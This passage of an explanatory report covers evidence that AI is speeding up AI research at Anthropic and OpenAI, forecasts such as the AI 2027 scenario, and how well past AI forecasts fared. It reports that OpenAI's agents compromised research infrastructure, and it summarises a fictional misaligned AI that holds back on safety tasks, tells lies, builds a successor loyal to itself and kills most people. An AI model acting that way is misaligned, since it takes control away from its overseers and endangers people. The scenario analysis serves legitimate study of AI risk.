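The figure also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the ratio larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the old pace resuming afterwards. However, the newer unreleased models do not fit that reading, which strengthens the case for a lasting change.

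In its second estimate, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

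Outsiders can do little to check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying the material could help competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The published data do not establish the 80% figure, so a reader who accepts it is relying on METR's judgment. One reason to take that judgment seriously is that METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed where the redactions mattered.

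Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, measured against the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in a private version of the report, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators there. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

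### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) tried to work out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's calculation treats effective compute as the product of training compute and the gains from better algorithms, or "compute multipliers", so their growth rates (on a logarithmic scale) add. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so compute multipliers have to grow three times as fast as before. If algorithms had been contributing two-thirds of the growth, compute multipliers would have to grow 2.5 times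 as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

She then applies a Cobb-Douglas function that gives equal weight to labour and compute for experiments. Research output rises with the square root of labour, so for compute multipliers to grow 2 to 3 times as fast as before requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the figure today may be about ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

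The equal weighting is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it. This table keeps everything else in the second step the same and changes only the weight of labour:

| Weight of labour (α) | Labour needed if multipliers grow 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8× | 4.0× | 5.2× |
| 1/2 (Cotra) | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| 1/3 | 8× | 15.6× | 27× |

The labour needed also falls quickly if the estimate of overall progress is lower. If that estimate is METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2, and algorithms and training compute still contribute equally, compute multipliers grow 1.8 times as fast and only 3.2 times as much labour is needed.

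Cotra notes that ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, answered with emoji reactions, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a similar survey for its small sample and its framing, and said that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

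Counts of code are no better as a check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note from METR (2026) put that figure into METR's own Cobb-Douglas function, with code and everything else as the two inputs. If AI helped only with coding, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output for a researcher who spent half their time coding, and 1.7 times for one who spent a quarter.

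Cotra warns in the subtitle of her essay that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. By her formula, if algorithms and training compute again start from equal contributions, reaching four times the old pace would require compute multipliers to grow seven times as fast as they used to. That takes 49 times the labour, compared with 9 times for twice the old pace. Self-reported gains have been rising steeply, however. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was a fourfold gain in output. If the true figure had tripled between then and October and kept tripling every seven months, it would pass 49 in about July 2027. Both ends of that trend are self-reports gathered by different methods, so the date deserves little confidence.

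Even an undisputed doubling would not prove that *r* is above 1. Anthropic is still hiring people and buying chips, and AI combined with those inputs can speed up progress for a while, though progress might slow down again without the new staff and chips.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

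They concentrated on the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. They used several methods to date it:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
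| Extend staff's self-reported speed-up exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model, assuming that software progress can sustain its own acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
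| The same, keeping only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |

Research taste is skill in choosing which experiments to run. The first method gives July or September, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the inputs. The fourth gives December if the staff's self-reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. The first four methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late, but self-reports may be too optimistic.

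Assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

The filtered model needs the most care. It discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate and takes the date from those that remain. If a model assigned an event less than a 4% chance and the event then happened, the remaining runs are unusual ones for that model, and the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with it and reached no strong conclusion.

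METR's estimate could also be too high. Suppose someone had believed the 4%, and thought METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up was real as if it was not. That person should now put the chance that it is real at about 29%. If the report were a hundred times as likely, the chance would be 81%. The forecasters had never treated their model as conclusive, and they had other evidence as well, so a large revision was reasonable. But they name METR's report as the biggest single source of that revision, and several of the methods in the table use either that report or Anthropic's figures about itself. If those sources overstate AI's contribution, all of these methods will give dates that are too early.

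The news surprised some specialists less than others. Mowshowitz writes that he had already made his large revisions, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

### What AI agents do inside the companies

OpenAI's figures make a tenfold gain in research labour harder to believe, at least for OpenAI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

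This unevenness limits the total gain. If AI did three-quarters of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would be four times faster. For a tenfold gain, no more than a tenth of the original work could still run at human speed. Agents that fail more than half of their half-day tasks seem some way from that. But a failed attempt may still save a researcher time, and Anthropic may be further ahead.

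OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had given a more flattering number in September, reporting that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) objects that this measures how long agents run, not what they find out. The OpenAI report also said that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the supply of chips had also grown. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, which is later than the AI Futures Project's dates for a system that would need no human colleagues.

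Anthropic's data show the same split between doing research and directing it. The company regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

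There is less evidence on judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had erred, the results show that its models improved, but not that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general.

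### Compute, algorithms and the case for a slowdown in progress

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a rare inside account written on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), said that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated the amount. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

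The two parts of that account change Cotra's estimate in opposite directions. If algorithms had been contributing four-fifths of the growth, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double overall progress, which takes five times the labour if labour and compute have equal weight in research. If compute matters more than labour, the requirement goes back up, to about 11 times the labour with a weight of two-thirds on compute. Faster research also matters more to the feedback loop, because it acts on the larger source of growth, but the number of chips available for experiments limits how fast research can go.

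In the essay, Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. It doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a steady loss curve would not rule out rapid gains in the skills that research needs.

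The most interesting sceptical argument is that AI has sped up research but the gains will not keep coming. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to climb for the rest. If that is right, a new model brings a burst of improvements that is a poor guide to the next year's rate, and Anthropic's doubled pace could partly be such a burst. The rejoinder is that each new model can make improvements that earlier models could not. Sustained gains then depend on whether models' abilities grow faster than the improvements within their reach run out, which is again the question about *r*.

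*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, along with other material, so sceptics cannot examine the reasoning. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but says it could if more compute and data do not produce good research judgment, or if chips and electricity run short.

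Faster research alone would not make AI transformative. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes how fast models improve from how much they affect the economy, which depends on deployment and adoption. It suggests that better models will do less to remove barriers to deployment and adoption than people assume.

### If companies slow down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and by late 2026 that assumption was in doubt. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slower pace. Pachocki later proposed that each company adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross a limit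 only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set standard. Kaplan published his loss curve in response. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures on AI-led research to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

Researchers can offset much of a partial slowdown by moving work to other models, as happened at OpenAI. After discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI studied, its researchers used 59% less computing power for Astra-class models, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop.

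An unconditional forecast has to include the probability of an effective slowdown. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50% chance of AI that dominates top experts before 2028 if nobody slows down. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out such AI before 2028, the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

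## What do written scenarios add to probability estimates?

A forecaster might give a 35% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028. That number leaves out most of what a government would want to know, such as which company would own the AI, whether outsiders would know it existed, and how rival countries would respond. A written *scenario* supplies these details by following just one of the possible courses of events that a forecast spreads probability over, and events will almost certainly not unfold exactly as it describes.

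Writing a scenario can help forecasters notice when beliefs that seem reasonable separately are inconsistent. Someone might expect AI to automate research by 2028, chips to stay scarce, and the leading companies to remain a few months apart. To put these into one dated story, the writer has to describe a month in which all three are true, and may find that they can't be. Writing the scenario also exposes assumptions that a percentage can hide, and gives critics dated claims to check.

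*AI 2027* is the best-known written scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues called their task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. They still thought it worth attempting, just as the US military finds it worthwhile to game out a war over Taiwan.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, he recalls in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames in which players make decisions for governments and companies. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several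 drafts to make them more engaging.

The team published numerical forecasts alongside the story, but these shaped it less than readers might assume. The team forecast computing power early and used the results directly in the story. For the AI's goals, it listed several hypotheses and chose the one it thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late. They helped the team space out the milestones, but Lifland says moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

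### The plot and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues give each of its systems an effect on the pace of algorithmic progress, compared with humans working without AI:

| Date in the story | System | Ability | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management | 1.5× |
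| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human | 4× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50× |

China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and begins to merge its AI companies' research. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. By autumn, the leading Chinese project is only two months behind, and the White House fears losing the race.

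Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas. The older Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been holding back. OpenBrain's human safety researchers learn of this and other warning signs and circulate a memo. A whistleblower leaks the memo in October, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

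The scenario splits into two endings at this vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. Politicians and generals come to depend on the successor, which directs the construction of a robot economy in 2028. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a sham peace deal, under which both countries switch to a jointly designed AI that serves neither country. In mid-2030, that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

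In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from one another, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the system down. They replace it with weaker models whose written reasoning humans can follow. OpenBrain loses its lead over China as a result. The president has rival American companies' chips transferred to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, and by February 2028 it is slowly pulling ahead again. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, apparently under human control. Alexander (2025), in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, expected that even in a successful outcome, power would by default go to fewer than a hundred technology magnates and government officials, an arrangement he called "technofeudalism".

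In AI 2027, humanity's survival turns on the votes of two committee members, but those votes matter only because of two other assumptions. One is that the researchers catch Agent-4, although Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it very plausible that nobody would. The other is that a few months are enough to find a training method that gives AI the right goals. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a good ending that would hold up even if this took much longer. They couldn't make one realistic, because it needed more cooperation between governments than they found believable. A person could assign a probability to "AI goes well" without noticing that their own beliefs about the race with China make it unlikely.

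Later writers can also change an assumption and see how the story changes. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the assumption that one American company is far ahead and gives OpenBrain two rivals, each a month behind. The change reflected the industry at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead.

### Why the story happens in 2027

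When the project began, 2027 was both Kokotajlo's median and his most likely year. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and the team's medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and, as Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one that moves faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team considered possible.

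Stories written step by step tend to predict events too early for another reason. If a plot has four independent steps, each with a 70% chance of taking six months and a 30% chance of taking 18, a writer who picks the likelier duration every time gets a story lasting 24 months. But the chance that no step is delayed is only 24%. The most likely total, which is also the median, is 36 months, with exactly one delay. Each delay adds a year, and no step can finish early enough to offset it.

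### The conjunction problem

Every detail a writer adds makes a scenario less likely to come true as written. If a scenario needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 80% per step, it is 11%.

People often judge a scenario more likely when details are added, because details make it easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. They asked other forecasters how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was together with a suspension of relations. The typical estimate for the combination was more than three times as high, even though it could not happen without a suspension. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* feeling more certain about its ending may be making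 the same mistake.

Lifland accepts the trade-off. He told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to argue with. The team tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. He remembers giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the kind of goal the AI has in the story.

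Many of these details can be wrong without changing the ending. Lifland thinks that humans have lost once misaligned AIs are running everything and everyone defers to them, and that the biological weapons are just one way the ending could happen. If five of the ten steps in the earlier example have substitutes that lead to the same outcome, only the other five have to happen as described, and the chance that all five do is 59%.

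One step in a scenario may also make another more likely. Lifland thinks a quick rise to superintelligence is more likely if coding is automated early, because that would suggest AI needs less computing power to improve than people had thought. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If the first raises the chance of the second to 80%, the chance of both is 40%.

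This reply works for the details, but not for the steps the outcome can't happen without. The race ending requires AI that greatly speeds up its own development, ends up with the wrong goals, and gets past the people checking it. Forecasters who estimate the probability of catastrophe also have to estimate how likely those steps are, and a well-told story is no evidence of that.

Choosing the likeliest event at every point also produces a story with too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include it, yet it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few strange events, though adding one gives critics an easy target.

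### How the story compares with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by February 2026. For each numerical prediction, it estimates a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if the real quantity moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. Averaged by category, the multipliers came to 0.58–0.66, and the paper gives an overall figure of about 0.65. Averaging the individual predictions gave 0.75, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse guide.

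In the story, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, which moved the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

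OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's prediction of $18 billion, although its valuation reached $500 billion a few months later than predicted. Scores on coding benchmarks were well below the predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The speed-up that AI gave to research also looked behind schedule, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

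One of the grades depends on which prediction counts as the original. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

A later note from Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% as of July 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Part of this rise may come from the graders dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The story's biggest numerical miss was the importance the public attaches to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the graders used. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the mid-2026 chapter, but the story's six-month gap between the best Chinese and American models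 was close to the real gap of about seven months.

The team gave these grades to its own work, and they cover the least eventful part of the scenario. Even a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would provide little evidence about whether AI systems will deceive their developers in 2027. Using a single multiplier also assumes that events are unfolding as they do in the scenario, at a constant fraction of its pace. Research speed-up, one of the measures furthest behind in February, was five months ahead of the scenario by November, according to the same group's reading of METR's work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo uses the multiplier cautiously. In August, a pace of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, earlier than his other methods did, and he made his forecast just one month earlier because of it.

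### Criticism of the timeline model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique of the numbers behind the story. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* focuses on the forecast of when AI would automate coding, especially its superexponential curve, which the modellers gave a little under half the weight. The curve starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting length.

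The starting point therefore hardly matters. Lifland had estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. If that means ten work-years, the curve takes about 37 months to reach it from 15 minutes and about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

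By contrast, halving the 10% figure would double the 45 months to 90. The original model still used 10% as an exact value, and titotal found little justification for it.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, agreed to withdraw one of his arguments, and added uncertainty about the 10% in an updated model. He still expects superexponential growth, but he told AXRP that the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations.

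The criticism weakens the research behind the story more than the story itself. Kokotajlo had settled on 2027 before the model existed, and Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's result of December 2028. The model's flaws do not show that 2027 was an unreasonable guess, but they do mean that readers should treat the date as the judgment of a few well-informed people. Many had taken the story seriously, titotal suspected, because the research behind it looked rigorous.

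### Slower paths and official scenarios

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a very different future. Their "normal" technologies include ones as transformative as electricity and the internet. They treat inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades, because adoption happens only as fast as people, organizations and laws change. They expect adoption to be especially slow in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

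The essay is harder to grade than *AI 2027* because it has no month-by-month plot, but it makes some checkable claims. One is that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

The two accounts conflict most sharply over what happens after AI becomes very capable. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, generals hand control to an AI within months, and factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect regulations, safety testing and institutional caution to keep change far slower than that. Evidence that AI is accelerating research supports the early chapters of *AI 2027* but does not settle this dispute. The rapid growth of AI revenue is evidence against the slower view, though companies can buy AI long before they reorganize their work around it.

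The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, members of both teams agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not behave like one if it were deployed in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to exist.

Governments usually write several scenarios at once. The UK Government Office for Science published five for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). The scenarios differ in what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

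| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models | Misuse and accidents |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but narrow systems, controlled by technology firms | Job losses and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems with many different owners | Widespread malicious use |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very capable general systems, spreading quickly through the economy | Uncertainty about whether the systems are safe |
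| AI Disappoints | Modest improvements on the systems of 2023 | Slow adoption and disappointed investors |

Five variables with only two settings each would give 32 combinations, so the five scenarios are a small selection. The officials did not assign them probabilities, so a reader who gives each one a 20% chance is adding a new forecast. The scenarios are meant for testing policies. For example, licensing a handful of large developers might work well if a few firms control the technology, but would do little in the "Wild West" scenario. A set like this covers more possibilities than *AI 2027*, but describes none of them in enough detail to show whether its events could happen in the order given.

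### A scenario as a recommendation

Kokotajlo and his colleagues insisted that *AI 2027* was a prediction and that they hoped it would not come true. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what they think people should do, and its subtitle calls it the least bad plan they know of. In the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China reach a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, the world spends a cautious decade learning to align AI and spreading its power widely, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Under the agreement, several companies in several countries develop AI slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

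The 2040 date is therefore a target, and averaging it with forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive would be a mistake. A pace multiplier would not fairly test the plan either. If superintelligence arrived in 2029 because no government had tried to negotiate a deal, that would not show the plan was unworkable. Critics can instead ask whether inspectors could detect a secret project, and whether either country would keep to the deal if it thought it was winning.

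## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Most other forecasters whose predictions can now be checked expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, especially in mathematics, and underestimated how much money it would earn. They were more accurate about employment and economic growth, on which AI has so far had little effect.

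### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The organizers recruited 169 people, some superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and the institute published the scores in September 2025.

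AI produced the biggest surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results that came true:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
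| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, against 1 in 500 for the experts. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have missed on all four, so the table is closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Forecasters had made the same error before. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH in 2021, and progress was much faster than predicted, as Steinhardt (2022) described in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*

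The experts' better record on AI did not make them more accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but in climate technology this made them less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

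Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which both rules predict well. Taking the median of the participants' answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

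### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, surveyed people who already expected rapid change and so seemed especially likely to overestimate AI in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, though few had more than five years of it. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in ESPAI did, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

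| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
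| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The others were less accurate than they look, because on the log-odds scale, Cybench scores rose nearly twice as far as the median respondent expected, and SWE-bench Verified scores rose only about half as far as expected.

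Respondents could forecast benchmark scores by extending recent trends, and the latest scores were especially informative. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Respondents who knew about o3 had to predict less than a doubling over the following year, while those who didn't had to predict a twentyfold rise. Forecasts for Cybench were wrong partly because many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, for fear of scrutiny.

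Forecasters had no such run of good data on revenue, and the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. It relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure supplied. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, which would have closed about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because forecasters underestimated growth. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

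The median forecast of public concern was about three times too high. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to bring AI to the public's attention, but neither had done so by the end of 2025. Epoch AI suspects that others just picked a small round number. Customers spent far more than expected despite this lower level of concern, which is some evidence against assuming that AI's effects on society all move together.

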